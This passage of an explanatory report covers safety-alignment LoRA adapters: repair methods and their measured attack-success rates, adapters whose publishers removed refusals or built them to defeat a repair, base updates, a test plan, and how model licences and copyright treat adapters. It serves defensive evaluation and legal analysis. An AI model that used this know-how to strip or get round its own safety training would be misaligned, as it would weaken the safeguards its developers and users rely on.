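All three methods did well in the papers that introduced them and worse afterwards. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after repair. The models and training data differ between columns.

| Method | Original paper | Test by Marchenko Breneur and colleagues (Llama) | Test by Arazzi and colleagues |
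|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | 86.67 → 6.67 | 60.58 → 62.12 | 71.39 → 53.71 |
| SPLoRA | 25.23 → 4.61 | 60.58 → 52.31 | 54.14 → 46.78 |
| CSULoRA | 60.58 → 1.73 | Same as original | 54.14 → 43.63 |

Both sets of retests came from researchers with a rival method to promote, and Marchenko Breneur and colleagues ran the older methods at their default settings, so better tuning might have helped. Results also varied between models at the same setting. Safe LoRA did nothing useful for the Llama model in the table, but it cut attack success on Gemma from 48.85% to 4.04%. C would have to test any repaired adapter as thoroughly as an unrepaired one.

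Ponkshe and colleagues found that V doesn't isolate safety, which is one likely reason for the failures. They also compared updates from useful, harmful and safety training, and the harmful and safety updates were never the most similar pair.

Arazzi and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that no single safety correction would suit both a medical adapter and a legal one. For each field, they subtracted the domain-only adapter from its safety-trained version to find the correction it needed. The corrections for different fields were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028. However, the two versions of the same adapter had a similarity of only 0.207, which suggests that much of each "correction" may have been ordinary variation between training runs.

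If A's base is only pretrained, C's obvious choice of aligned copy is the base with B's adapter merged in. V is then B's update, which has rank 16, and projecting a task adapter onto 16 directions out of 4,096 would probably destroy most of what the adapter had learned. If A also publishes an instruct model, C can use that instead, but the repair would then follow A's idea of alignment rather than B's.

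#### Learning the repair from examples

Arazzi and colleagues' own method, NeWTral, trains separate networks to rewrite adapters. Its developer first makes pairs of adapters, each with a domain-only version and a safety-trained version. The researchers used 64 pairs for each base model. The developer then trains two networks to turn the domain-only version into the safety-trained one, one by making small changes and the other by making large ones. A third network, the router, sets how the two results are mixed, based on simple statistics of each matrix such as the average and spread of its weights. C passes the downloaded adapter through this system once and loads the output as usual. The pass took about nine minutes on a 7-billion-parameter model.

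Across the seven models, NeWTral reduced attack success from about 70% to about 13%. It lowered accuracy on questions from the adapters' fields by 3.7 points, compared with 2.8 for retraining with safety data. On Llama 3.1 8B, the closest match to A's base, accuracy fell by 8.8 points.

C wouldn't need an aligned copy of the model or any training data, but someone would have to build a translator for A's particular base. B is the obvious candidate, since it already has safety data for that model. The published translators work on pretrained-only bases and rank-32 adapters. Adapters of other ranks need a conversion step, and an instruct base would need its own set of pairs.

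The method was much less effective on adapters that the researchers hadn't made themselves. Across 14 adapters downloaded from Hugging Face, including some whose publishers had deliberately removed refusals, harmful answers fell from 49.2% to 34.9% of responses, though two of the adapters became slightly worse. Out of 1,000 responses, 207 changed from harmful to safe and 61 changed from safe to harmful. A publisher who has a copy of the translator can also prepare an adapter to defeat it, and one such adapter answered 85.0% of harmful questions after treatment. NeWTral could help C repair a carelessly made adapter, but it gives little protection against a malicious one.

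### When A updates the base

If C loads B's old adapter on a new version of A's base model, the resulting weights are W₀ plus A's changes plus an alignment update that B fitted to W₀.

Aharon and colleagues found this problem while preparing their merging experiment. One adapter listed for Llama 3.1 had been trained on Llama 3, which has matrices of the same shapes. The mathematics score fell by 21.7 points with that adapter in the mixture and by 9.2 without it. They then checked 80 randomly chosen public adapters for a matching base and an update large enough to have any effect. Only 7.5% passed both checks, and 66% of those that would load declared a different base from the one under test. The checks are quick and C should run them on every download, but the researchers point out that they do not test for safety. A harmful adapter with the right base and a large update would pass.

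An old adapter sometimes keeps working on an updated base. *ReLoRA* (2026) tested direct reuse on updated versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the result depended on how the base had changed. Performance could suffer if the update altered internal representations that the task relied on. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) tries to prevent this by training adapters to depend less on one version of the base. B cannot tell from either result whether refusals will survive an update. A small loss of accuracy might be acceptable in a summarising tool, but a similar loss in an alignment adapter could let through attacks that it used to stop.

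An old adapter may not fit a new generation of the base at all. *Heirloom* (2026), which deals with personal adapters on phones, describes an upgrade in which the new model had fewer layers, a different kind of attention in three quarters of them, and a larger vocabulary with new token numbers. Many of the matrices that the old adapter modified no longer existed, so the paper trains a new adapter using the old personalised model as a teacher. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) instead converts the old adapter without any training data. It aligns the main directions of the two models' weights, then uses that alignment to translate the update for the new model. The paper reports success between Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.

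These methods are most useful to people who no longer have their training data. B still has its safety examples, and training on a few thousand of them takes little compute, so B should retrain its adapter for each new version of the base and use the old adapter only for comparison. A can help by giving B the new weights before the public release. C should stay on the old base until B's new adapter is ready.

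### A test plan for C

C can't use any of the shortcuts above to predict how a combination will behave from its parts, so it has to test the models it will run.

| What to load | What the test shows |
|---|---|
| The base alone | What users get if every adapter fails to load |
| The base and B's adapter | The standard that every other combination has to meet |
| The base and each task adapter | What users get if that adapter replaces B's |
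| The base, B's adapter and every set of task adapters C will offer | Whether the alignment survives in the real product |

Each test needs harmful prompts, harmless prompts that look suspicious, and ordinary tasks. For a specialised adapter, C should add harmful questions from its field, because a chemistry adapter may give a more dangerous answer to a chemistry question than the base could. C also needs to use the same judge throughout, because a change of judge could easily hide a real difference or create a false one. Attack success for the same domain-only Llama 3.1 8B adapters was 60.56%, 66.85% or 90.44%, depending on which of Arazzi and colleagues' three judges scored the answers.

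The number of prompts matters too. If none of 300 independent harmful prompts succeeds, the true attack success rate on prompts of that kind could still be as high as about 1%.

The number of combinations doubles with each optional adapter, because each can be on or off. With B's adapter always loaded and ten optional task adapters, C would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 models to test. At 20 minutes each, that would take one machine about two weeks, running continuously. If each task adapter could also run at half strength, there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 models.

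C can avoid most of this work by limiting how many task adapters can be combined. If it allows only one at a time, there are 11 combinations to test, including B's adapter alone. If it allows up to two, there are 56, and testing them would take less than a day. But even if every pair passes, a set of three could still fail because small losses can add up.

A new base or alignment adapter requires C to retest every combination. A new version of one task adapter requires it to retest half of the 1,024 combinations, or 10 of the 56. C also has to repeat the tests if it changes an adapter's strength, the method of combining the files, or the precision of the stored weights. To make sure customers only get combinations that have passed, C can extend its gateway's check from single adapter names to a list of approved combinations.

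## What existing model licences say about adapters

C needs permission to run the combinations it has tested and wants to offer. A's licence covers the base weights and B's covers the adapter, and their conditions may differ. It is difficult to tell whether A's conditions also apply to B's adapter, which contains none of A's weights. Some model licences settle this in a definition, while others use wording that lawyers wrote for ordinary software. Whether a court would enforce any of these terms is a separate question.

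### The split releases of 2023

By the spring of 2023, several groups were releasing assistant training separately from a licensed base model, mostly for legal reasons. Meta had offered LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, to researchers who applied for it, under a licence that allowed only non-commercial research. The groups turned it into chat assistants and wanted to share them, but they understood the licence to prohibit publishing a model that contained Meta's weights.

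The best known of these assistants was Vicuna, from the research group LMSYS. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card*, the group trained LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared online. It then published a weight delta under a non-commercial licence. To use the delta, a user had to obtain LLaMA, add the delta to it and save the sum as a new model. The delta for the 13-billion-parameter version took up 26 gigabytes, so releasing a delta instead of the full model saved no space. In its instructions, LMSYS said it released a delta to comply with the LLaMA licence.

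StableVicuna, which the research team CarperAI released in April 2023, came closer to a separate alignment file. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *StableVicuna* entry, CarperAI trained Vicuna further with reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained partly on people's preferences about helpful and harmless answers. CarperAI released its delta under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use and requires anyone who shares an adapted version to use the same licence. LLaMA stayed under Meta's terms. Anyone who added the two files together had a model under two licences, and could not relicense Meta's part to satisfy CarperAI's.

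OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, used a different operation, XOR, to publish its 30-billion-parameter assistant. XOR compares two files bit by bit, writing a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they match. If four bits of LLaMA are 1101 and the same four bits of the assistant are 1011, the published file contains 0110. Applying XOR to 0110 and 1101 gives back 1011, without the rounding error that subtraction can introduce. But the user needs an identical copy of the LLaMA file, because every wrong bit in it produces a wrong bit in the result.

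Two other projects published only LoRA adapters. Alpaca-LoRA used the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, including commercial use. Tim Dettmers and colleagues released the adapter weights for their Guanaco assistants under Apache 2.0, which is similarly permissive, but told users that Guanaco required LLaMA's weights and should be used according to LLaMA's licence. A company that read only "Apache 2.0" might have thought it could sell a Guanaco chatbot, but LLaMA's licence allowed only research use.

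These arrangements kept LLaMA's weights out of the published files, but they relied on users getting the base weights from Meta. A leaked copy of LLaMA was in wide circulation, according to the index. Anyone who published the complete Vicuna weights also gave away LLaMA, since subtracting the public delta from them left the base weights.

LMSYS stopped releasing Vicuna as a delta with version 1.3. The European Open Source AI Index's *Vicuna* entry records that later versions needed no delta, although LMSYS still told people to use them under LLaMA's licence. A new licence can't have been the reason for the change, because LMSYS had trained version 1.3 on the original LLaMA. Convenience is more likely. The legal reason for using deltas disappeared soon afterwards, when Meta's *Llama 2 Community License* (2023) let users create derivative works and distribute them, along with the model, as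 long as recipients got a copy of the agreement. Vicuna 1.5, built on Llama 2, carries that licence.

### What counts as a derivative

Most licences attach conditions to the base model and its "derivatives", so B's obligations depend on whether its adapter counts as a derivative. Several companies have written their own definitions of the term. Stability AI (2024) has a community licence for smaller businesses. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026) apply to its older Gemma models, while Gemma 4 uses Apache 2.0. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) covers its newest Llama family.

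NVIDIA has changed its terms several times. It updated its Open Model License in October 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025) and published a separate Open Model Agreement, which copies much of Apache 2.0, in April 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). In May, the Linux Foundation (2026) released OpenMDW-1.1, a short licence for AI models and the code, data and documents that come with them. The table also includes CreativeML Open RAIL-M, released with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. Like other RAIL licences, it allows free use and redistribution except for a list of harmful purposes.

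| Licence | Decisive words | Is B's separate adapter a derivative? |
|---|---|---|
| Stability AI, July 2024 | "low-rank adaptation" models | Yes, by name |
| Google, older Gemma models | "modifications to Gemma"; "works based on Gemma"; "transfer of patterns of the weights" | Almost certainly |
| CreativeML Open RAIL-M, 2022 | "modifications to the Model"; "works based on the Model" | Almost certainly |
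| NVIDIA, October 2025 | "modifications to the Model"; "works based on the Model" | Almost certainly |
| Meta, Llama 4 | "derivative works", with no definition | Unclear |
| Apache 2.0 and NVIDIA, April 2026 | not works that "remain separable from" the original | Probably not |
| OpenMDW-1.1 | no definition; covers materials "provided to you under this agreement" | The licence doesn't use the category |

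The phrase about transferring patterns, which appears in both Google's terms and the RAIL licence, mainly describes distillation, where a developer trains a second model to imitate the first. It fits an adapter poorly, because an adapter adjusts the original model rather than imitating it. Google's other two phrases cover modifications and works based on the model. B's file is a list of changes to A's weights, and B produced it by running A's model thousands of times, so it would be hard to argue that the file is neither.

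Meta's licence leaves the meaning of "derivative works" to copyright law, but its naming rule applies whether or not an adapter is one. Anyone who uses Llama to "create, train, fine tune, or otherwise improve an AI model" and then distributes that model must put "Llama" at the start of its name. B could object that an 84-megabyte file that does nothing by itself isn't an AI model, but the combined product certainly is one, and B can easily change the name.

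Apache 2.0's definition of derivative works excludes works that remain separable from the original and works that "merely link (or bind by name) to the interfaces of" it. Programmers wrote this with software libraries in mind. A program that calls a library doesn't become a derivative of it just because the two run together. An adapter resembles such a program in some ways. It is a separate file, and C can unload it without altering the base. It also binds to the base almost literally by name, because each of its matrices has a label, such as `layers.0.self_attn.q_proj`, that identifies which of A's matrices it modifies.

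On the other hand, a program normally uses a library through functions that the library's author provides for that purpose. An adapter changes the calculation inside every layer, and its numbers make sense only in relation to A's. A could argue that an attention matrix is not an "interface" and that the adapter can be stored separately but can't operate separately. The text favours B, since the test is whether the works "remain separable", and these do. But that sentence wasn't written with neural networks in mind.

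This argument no longer holds if C merges the adapter into the base. The merged file contains A's weights in altered form, so it is a derivative if anything is. A's licence can therefore cover the same 42 million numbers once C merges them, even if it didn't when B published them. Under Apache 2.0 the practical difference is small, because C only has to include the licence, keep the notices and mark the files it changed. Under a licence that restricts use, the difference could determine whether C may sell its product.

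### The guardrail clause

The definition of derivatives in a licence determines who has to follow A's terms, but not whether C has to keep the alignment switched on. NVIDIA's 2025 licences came closest to requiring that. The April version (NVIDIA, 2025) automatically ended the rights of anyone who disabled, bypassed or reduced the effect of a safety guardrail "contained in the Model". The October version makes an exception for users who put in "a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case".

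The April wording didn't require intent, which made it harsher than it looks. If refusals trained into the weights count as a guardrail, a company could lose its licence by fine-tuning on harmless data, which can weaken refusals without anyone noticing. The October exception gives that company a way to keep its licence, but it sets no measure of what is "substantially similar". If the original model lets through 3% of attacks and the replacement 6%, either side could claim to be right.

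#### Whether a separate adapter is "contained in the Model"

Both versions define the Model as the weights, software, configuration files and other material "shared under this Agreement". Whether an adapter is part of the Model therefore depends on who supplied it and on what terms, not on the number of files. If A publishes the adapter and the base together under this licence, the adapter is part of the Model, and C can't unload it without supplying something similar. C also can't lower the adapter's α in its settings file, because the clause also protects any "associated safety guardrail hyperparameter".

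In the hypothetical case, though, the adapter comes from B under B's own licence. A never shared it under the agreement, so it isn't part of the Model, and C can unload it without affecting anything the clause protects. If A's base is only pretrained, it may contain no guardrails. C could then remove every refusal from the product and keep its licence from A, even though that licence appears to have serious safety terms.

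A could counter that a guardrail anywhere in the combination counts, because the relevant paragraph opens by making both the Model "and any Derivative Model" subject to its terms, and A's base with B's adapter is presumably a Derivative Model. But in the next two sentences, the lawsuit clause covers claims against "the Model or a Derivative Model", while the guardrail clause mentions only the Model. Lawyers usually treat such a difference as deliberate, which weakens A's argument.

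C's licence can still come to depend indirectly on B's adapter. Suppose A's base is an instruct model with its own refusals, and C's contract-review adapter weakens them. C has reduced the effect of a guardrail in the Model, so it needs a similar replacement to keep its licence, and B's adapter could be that replacement. If C later drops B's adapter but keeps the contract-review one, it loses the exception for replacing a guardrail, and with it the licence. Dropping both adapters would not breach the licence, because C would be back to A's original weights. C's lawyers would need the gateway's records to know which adapters C was running.

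#### Meta's version

The Llama 4 licence incorporates Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which has a broader but milder rule. It forbids using the model to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". The measures don't have to be inside the model or be Meta's own. The same sentence later mentions functions "disabled by Meta", so the drafters named the company when they meant it. C could therefore break this rule by deliberately unloading B's adapter, even though B is not a party to the agreement.

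An accident, such as a missing file or a wrong model name, would not be a breach, because the rule requires intent. C could also argue that the rule covers only removals that break the law or violate others' rights, because it appears in a list of ways to "violate the law or others' rights". Meta also has to decide to terminate, whereas NVIDIA's clause ended rights automatically.

#### Why the clause is disappearing

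NVIDIA's April 2026 agreement has no guardrail clause. A month later, the Linux Foundation announced that NVIDIA would use OpenMDW-1.1, which has none either, for future releases of four model families. An NVIDIA vice president described the change as a move to a simpler and more consistent standard. In just over a year, NVIDIA had gone from automatic termination to no guardrail requirement. C may still find the clause in the licences of models that NVIDIA released earlier, so it should save a copy of each base's licence alongside its hashes.

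If A wants to require a separate adapter, it has to write its own licence term. The term could identify the adapter by its hash, require C to apply it to every customer request, and allow C to substitute another adapter that passes agreed tests. It should also let C turn the adapter off for testing, because otherwise C would break the licence each time it ran the start-up comparison that shows whether the adapter is working.

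### One product under three licences

To compare the effects of these differences, suppose A licenses its base model under three sets of terms in turn, Stability AI's, Meta's Llama 4 licence and NVIDIA's April 2026 agreement, with A named as the licensor in each. B publishes only the adapter, and C downloads both the base and the adapter.

| | Stability AI's terms | Meta's Llama 4 terms | NVIDIA's April 2026 terms |
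|---|---|---|---|
| May B charge for the adapter? | Yes, until its annual revenue passes $1 million | Yes, unless it was already enormous when A released the model | Yes |
| What must B pass on? | The agreement, a "Powered by" credit and a note of what it changed | A name that starts with A's model name, and probably a "Built with" credit | Probably nothing |
| May C run the base alone? | Yes, unless A's documentation says otherwise | Yes, but deliberately removing a safety measure may breach the use policy | Yes |
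| What if A ends B's licence? | B must delete the base and the adapter | B must delete the base | A can't, unless B sues someone for infringement over the model |

Stability AI's limit applies to all the revenue of a company and its affiliates, whether or not it comes from the model. If B earns $40,000 from the adapter and $1.2 million from consulting, B's licence ends and it has to ask A for another, which A can refuse. C has to meet the same limit separately because it assembles the parts itself. C's customers, such as a hospital that buys its chatbot, don't have to meet the limit, because the commercial terms exempt anyone who receives the model as part of a finished product.

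Under the Stability AI terms, A could also require the adapter through its documentation. Users must "adhere to the Documentation", which means the manuals and specifications that the licensor provides. If A's manual says to run the base only with an approved alignment adapter, C has arguably agreed to do so. A warning in B's documentation would have no such effect, since B isn't the licensor.

Meta's size limit applies only to companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release, so it is unlikely to affect B or C. The use policy might affect them, because it withholds the licence for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals and companies based in the European Union. The Llama 4 models are multimodal, so a B with its headquarters in Paris would have no right to train an adapter on them, although people in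 France could use a chatbot that someone else had built with them.

Under any of the three licences, B can set stricter terms for its adapter than A sets for the base. NVIDIA expressly allows users to license their modifications differently, and the other two licences recognise B as the owner of what it makes. B could forbid resale, limit the adapter to certain countries, or ban its use with task adapters that B hasn't tested. But B can't stop C from running the base alone. B's strongest penalty is to withdraw the adapter, which wouldn't deter a company that has already decided to run without it, so only A can effectively penalise that choice.

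The older Gemma terms go furthest in passing conditions on to later users. If A used them, B would have to include A's use restrictions in its own licence as an enforceable provision, give recipients a copy of A's terms, and add no conflicting terms. Google also counts a hosted service as distribution, so C would have to bind its chatbot customers to the same restrictions, even though they never receive a file. Google reserves the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", use that it reasonably believes breaks the terms, but nobody can remotely switch off a file that C keeps on its own servers.

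### OpenMDW and the position of B

OpenMDW-1.1 is much shorter than any of the company licences. Dolan submitted it on the Linux Foundation's behalf to the Open Source Initiative, which decides whether licences meet its definition of open source (*For Approval*, 2026). The licence lets people "deal in the Model Materials without restriction" and puts no limits on use or outputs. Anyone who redistributes the materials must keep the licence text and the relevant notices. Under it, C could run the base alone, and B could publish an adapter on any terms it liked.

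Adoption has been quick. By August, Dolan listed 19 NVIDIA models under version 1.1. The blogger cross (2026), in *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape*, counted 48 groups of models from 12 publishers under either version. That figure comes from the licence's own website and counts releases rather than users, but it suggests that C may soon encounter a base licensed on these terms.

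In the review, Dolan considered a publisher that distributes a model under OpenMDW and includes a component that someone else owns and offers under the MIT licence, as would happen if A bundled B's adapter with the base. In Dolan's view, the component normally stays under MIT alone and is not part of the Model Materials. Even if the publisher labels everything OpenMDW, the recipient still has the rights that the component's owner granted directly.

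Pamela Chestek, a lawyer who took part in the review, replied that the publisher could offer an unmodified component under both licences at once. Recipients would then have to comply with both. Dolan agreed that this was possible but denied that it would take away anyone's rights under the original licence. A can avoid the question by putting B's licence file next to B's adapter and stating in the release notes that the OpenMDW licence covers only the base.

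Richard Fontana of Red Hat also pointed out that the licence doesn't clearly define what belongs to a release. A release's materials might be spread across several websites, and a lawsuit over one model might end someone's rights to the documentation of another. Dolan answered that each agreement covers only what the publisher provided together under it, and he welcomed the idea of listing the contents in a manifest. For a base with a separate adapter, such a list would remove most of the doubt about which terms apply to which file.

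#### What happens if B sues A

The most serious dispute was about lawsuits. Apache 2.0 withdraws its patent licence from anyone who files a patent suit over the work. OpenMDW-1.1 ends all of a user's rights if that user sues anyone for patent or copyright infringement by the Model Materials, except in response to an earlier suit. Chestek opposed version 1.1 because of this rule. Copyright infringement requires copying, so the rule could protect a publisher that had deliberately taken another developer's work.

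Dolan replied that the developer can still sue and win damages or an injunction. It loses only its licence to the model it says is infringing. Dolan saw no reason why a wronged developer would want to keep using that model when others are available.

That reply is weaker for B than for most developers. Suppose A merges B's adapter into its next base without permission. If B sues, it loses the right to use that base, so it can't train or test a new adapter for A's customers while the case continues. B also can't simply move its adapter to another model. It would probably keep its rights to A's earlier base, since Dolan says each release is a separate agreement, but it could no longer make the adapter that customers would need if they upgraded.

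Chestek (2026), in *For Approval*, also objected to a paragraph that makes users "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights in the materials. Training data may include millions of copyrighted works, and nobody could clear them all. If a court read the paragraph as imposing a duty, a publisher could end a user's licence for failing to meet it. Dolan answered that the paragraph only assigns risk and creates no duty. Chestek thought the wording could support either reading and that the drafters should change it.

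The debate was long. The Open Source Initiative's *August 2026 Archives by thread* (2026) lists 102 messages on the review list from the day of the submission to the end of the month, when the licence was still under review. Approval would show C that the licence meets a public standard, but publishers can use it without approval, and several already do.

### Terms that come from the training data

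Licences other than A's can also restrict B's adapter. Jha's *guard-lora-t1c-mlp* is a LoRA adapter for Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small model that classifies text as safe, unsafe or controversial. The base is under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone sell products that use it, but the adapter is for research and evaluation only.

The restriction came from the data. Jha trained the adapter on 11,272 examples derived from the ExpGuardMix dataset, whose licence, CC BY 4.0, allows commercial use. However, downloaders must first affirm that they will use the dataset only for research. Jha treated the adapter as a derivative of the data and applied the research-only condition to it. It is debatable whether weights are a derivative of their training text, and other publishers have decided differently. Alpaca-LoRA's MIT licence, for instance, covered an adapter trained on data from a Stanford set released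 for non-commercial use.

Training an adapter on another model's outputs can bring in that model's licence too. For example, B might ask a Gemma model to write safe replies to 4,000 jailbreaks, then train the adapter for A's base on them. Google counts a model as a derivative of Gemma if its developer trained it on Gemma's outputs to make it perform similarly. Stability AI counts any model "derived from" its own model's output as a derivative, and Meta's naming rule covers models that a developer improved with Llama's outputs. The adapter could therefore carry obligations to a company that had no part in making A's base. B can avoid this by generating the replies with a model under a licence that doesn't restrict outputs, such as OpenMDW-1.1.

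### How terms get lost

Each of these conditions reaches C only if everyone earlier in the chain passes it on, and many don't. In 2025, Benjamin Laufer and colleagues mapped nearly two million models on Hugging Face and found that licences tended to become more permissive as developers adapted one another's models, often in violation of the original terms. Also in 2025, James Jewitt and colleagues compared the licences of models with those of software that used them. In 35.5% of cases, the software's developers had dropped restrictive terms by releasing their work under a permissive licence.

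Adapters make this mistake easy, although neither result measures alignment adapters specifically. A model page usually displays one licence, and an adapter's publisher may reasonably choose the one that covers the adapter file. If C merges that adapter into the base and publishes the result under the same label, the page won't show the base's terms, although they still apply. Public adapters are also easy to load on the wrong base, which can lead a user to follow the wrong licence.

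C can protect itself by adding a licence column to its bill of materials, with separate entries for the base, each adapter and, if B will disclose it, the training data. C has to comply with all of these licences. A chatbot that combines an Apache-licensed base with a research-only adapter can be used only for research, even if the files are merged. To sell the product, C has to either get commercial permission for the adapter or replace it and repeat the safety tests.

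## Whether a base licence can bind a separate adapter

A's licence can call B's adapter a derivative, but those words bind B only if A has a legal right behind them. Most licences rely on copyright, and on that basis A's argument has three steps:

1. Copyright protects the base weights.
2. B's adapter is a derivative work of those weights.
3. B therefore needs A's permission to distribute the adapter, and A can attach conditions to that permission.

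The second step depends on the first. *17.15 Copyright Interests—Derivative Work*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, notes that a work can be a derivative only if the earlier work is copyrightable. Both steps are doubtful under American law, where most of the relevant cases arise. If they fail, A can still rely on contract and trade secret law, but those apply to fewer people.

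### Copyright in the weights

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that weights are probably not copyrightable, for two reasons. First, the US Copyright Office requires a person to have creative control over a work. It compares prompting an image generator to instructing a commissioned artist, since the machine determines how to carry out the prompt. A chose the training data and the method, but the training process set each of the 8 billion weights. Second, American copyright excludes processes, systems and methods of operation, and a weights file is essentially a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

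A's best reply is to compare the weights to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. Few people can read object code, yet courts treat copying it as infringement, and anyone who downloads A's base weights makes an equally complete copy. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code comes from source code that a programmer wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original.

A could then draw an analogy with photography. A camera records the image, but copyright protects the photograph because a person chose the subject, the pose and the light. A developer that writes thousands of replies to give an assistant a particular character has also made creative choices. This argument suits an instruct model better than a pretrained-only base, which learned from whatever passed an automatic filter. It answers only the objection about authorship, so A would still have to show that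 the weights contain something expressive as well as functional.

A's other arguments are weaker. It could claim copyright in its training data as a compilation, but American law protects a compilation only if the selection was creative. Even then, Henderson and Lemley doubt that a model resembles its dataset closely enough for the claim to succeed. A could also train the base to memorise text that A owns, then claim that the weights contain that text. But authors who sue AI companies make the same claim about their own books, so A would be helping their case. The software that ships with a model is the part most likely to be protected, but B can load the same weights with other software.

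Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sought damages or an injunction for a breach of its model terms, though companies had suspended accounts and sent takedown notices. One possible reason is that a developer that trained on scraped websites may not want courts to enforce online terms strictly. The lack of lawsuits leaves A without a successful case to cite, but it doesn't show how a court would rule.

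McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, extends the argument from model weights to "internal parameter updates", which are what a LoRA adapter contains. If McCabe is right, copyright supports B's licence for the adapter no more than it supports A's licence for the base.

### What the adapter takes from the base

The closest authority on the second step is the Ninth Circuit's *Oracle Int'l Corp. v. Rimini St., Inc.* (2024). Oracle sells PeopleSoft, a program that companies use for tasks such as payroll. Rimini Street competes with Oracle to support PeopleSoft customers and writes updates for the program. A trial court held that these updates were derivative works because they work only with PeopleSoft, even where they contained none of Oracle's code.

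The appeals court rejected that test. It found that the Copyright Act's examples of derivative works, such as translations, abridgments and film versions, all incorporate material from the original. The court wrote that an add-on must do the same to count as a derivative, and that "mere interoperability isn't enough." An add-on can incorporate material literally, by including the original's code, or nonliterally, by taking something like a game's story.

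B's adapter copies nothing literally, because ordinary LoRA training never moves any of A's weights into the file. A's stronger argument is that B calculated every adjustment by running text through the base, so a different base would have produced a different adapter. But that shows only that the base influenced the adapter. McCabe warns that courts considering training data should not treat influence as incorporation. Bracha (2024), in *Generating Derivatives*, similarly argues that authors who sue AI companies must show that the accused work incorporates their expression. A would have trouble disagreeing, because if influence were enough, A's base might itself be a derivative of every book and website it was trained on.

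The adapter repeats the names and dimensions of A's matrices. It needs them to fit the base, so a court would probably consider them functional. But the Ninth Circuit didn't decide which nonliteral parts of Oracle's software deserve protection, so A could still argue that the names and dimensions do.

B's position also depends on how it makes the file.

| What B publishes | What it contains of A's base | Derivative, if copyright covers the weights? |
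|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA adapter | Names and dimensions of matrices | Probably not |
| Adapter with retrained token embeddings | A modified copy of one of A's largest matrices | Probably |
| Converted OLoRA adapter | Numbers calculated directly from A's matrices | Arguable |
| Merged model | All of A's weights, many of them modified | Almost certainly |

Token embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent tokens. If B adds new tokens, its training software may save the whole embedding matrix in the adapter file. For a model the size of A's, that is about 525 million numbers, which increases the file from 84 megabytes to more than 1.1 gigabytes. OLoRA starts training from a slice of the base's own matrices, and converting the adapter to the standard format puts that slice in the file. B can keep both the embedding matrix and the slice out of the file by adding no tokens and using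 LoRA's ordinary starting values.

The *Rimini* rule still applies in the western states, and the jury instruction, revised in September 2025, includes it. But the case is unlikely to show how a trial court would apply the rule, because the companies settled in July 2025 (Tactical Law Group, *Oracle v. Rimini Street*, 2025). Rimini agreed to stop supporting PeopleSoft by the end of July 2028, after which Oracle will drop the case. According to a financial filing by Rimini Street, neither side admitted wrongdoing. Courts elsewhere in the country can adopt a different rule.

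### Game add-ons and kernel modules

The Ninth Circuit drew on two of its older video game cases, which had opposite results. *Galoob v. Nintendo* (1992) concerned the Game Genie, a device that sat between a game cartridge and the console and altered the game by blocking the value of a single byte sent from the cartridge. The device was useless without a Nintendo game but contained no part of one, and the court held that it was not a derivative work.

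In *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), a company sold extra levels that players had built for the game Duke Nukem 3D. The opinion, which OpenJurist reproduces, divides the game into an engine, a library of artwork and a set of MAP files. The extra levels referred to the artwork but contained none of it. The court still held that the levels were derivative works, because they continued the game's story, with its plot, characters and mood.

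Like those levels, an adapter is a small file that is useless without a larger work. But Micro Star lost because it had copied a story, and a matrix of weights contains no story. The adapter works more like the Game Genie, since it changes the result while leaving the original intact. It changes far more than one byte, but the court's test depends on what an add-on contains, not how much it alters. A could perhaps argue that an instruct model with a distinctive personality has something like a character. That would matter only if B's adapter reproduced the personality, and there is no reason to expect that of an adapter trained on refusals.

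Programmers have argued for decades over a similar question, whether the licence of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, covers modules, which are separate files that the kernel loads while it runs. The licence, the GPL, requires anyone who distributes a derivative to share the source code on the same terms. Some companies wanted to sell proprietary modules. The technology lawyer Heather Meeker, in *9th Circuit Clarifies Derivative Works of Software*, calls their approach a "meal kit". The vendor supplies the module, and the customer combines it with the kernel. The combination may be a derivative, but the customer never distributes it, so the duty to share source code doesn't apply. Opponents replied that the module was already a derivative, because it had to include part of the kernel's interface.

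Meeker concludes that after *Rimini*, a module is not necessarily a derivative, at least in the Ninth Circuit, though a particular module might still copy too much. B has a better case than the module makers because its adapter includes even less of the original. But Meeker also notes that most module developers stopped arguing that their modules weren't derivatives years ago and released their work under the GPL, partly because of pressure from the Linux community. A could get a similar result without going to court, because B needs early access to new versions of the base and A can refuse it to a publisher that ignores A's terms.

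### When C makes the combination

B ships only the adapter, and C combines it with the base. If A's licence lets C modify the base, as most model licences do, C infringes nothing by adding an adapter, so B can't be liable for helping. If A instead forbade adapters it hadn't approved, C would breach the licence by loading B's adapter, and might also infringe copyright if it covers the weights.

B's liability would be indirect. American law can hold a supplier responsible for a customer's infringement, but generally only if the supplier encouraged it or sold something with little lawful use. An adapter for a properly licensed base has an obvious lawful use. B would take a greater risk if it instructed customers to merge the adapter into a base whose licence prohibited merging.

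A ban on outside adapters could also backfire, because courts may refuse to enforce a copyright that its owner misuses. Henderson and Lemley describe *Alcatel v. DGI* (1999), in which the owner of telephone-switching software licensed it for use only with its own equipment. A competitor copied the software to make compatible cards. The court found misuse, because the licence gave the owner indirect control over products in which it had no copyright. B could argue the same if A let customers run only A's adapters.

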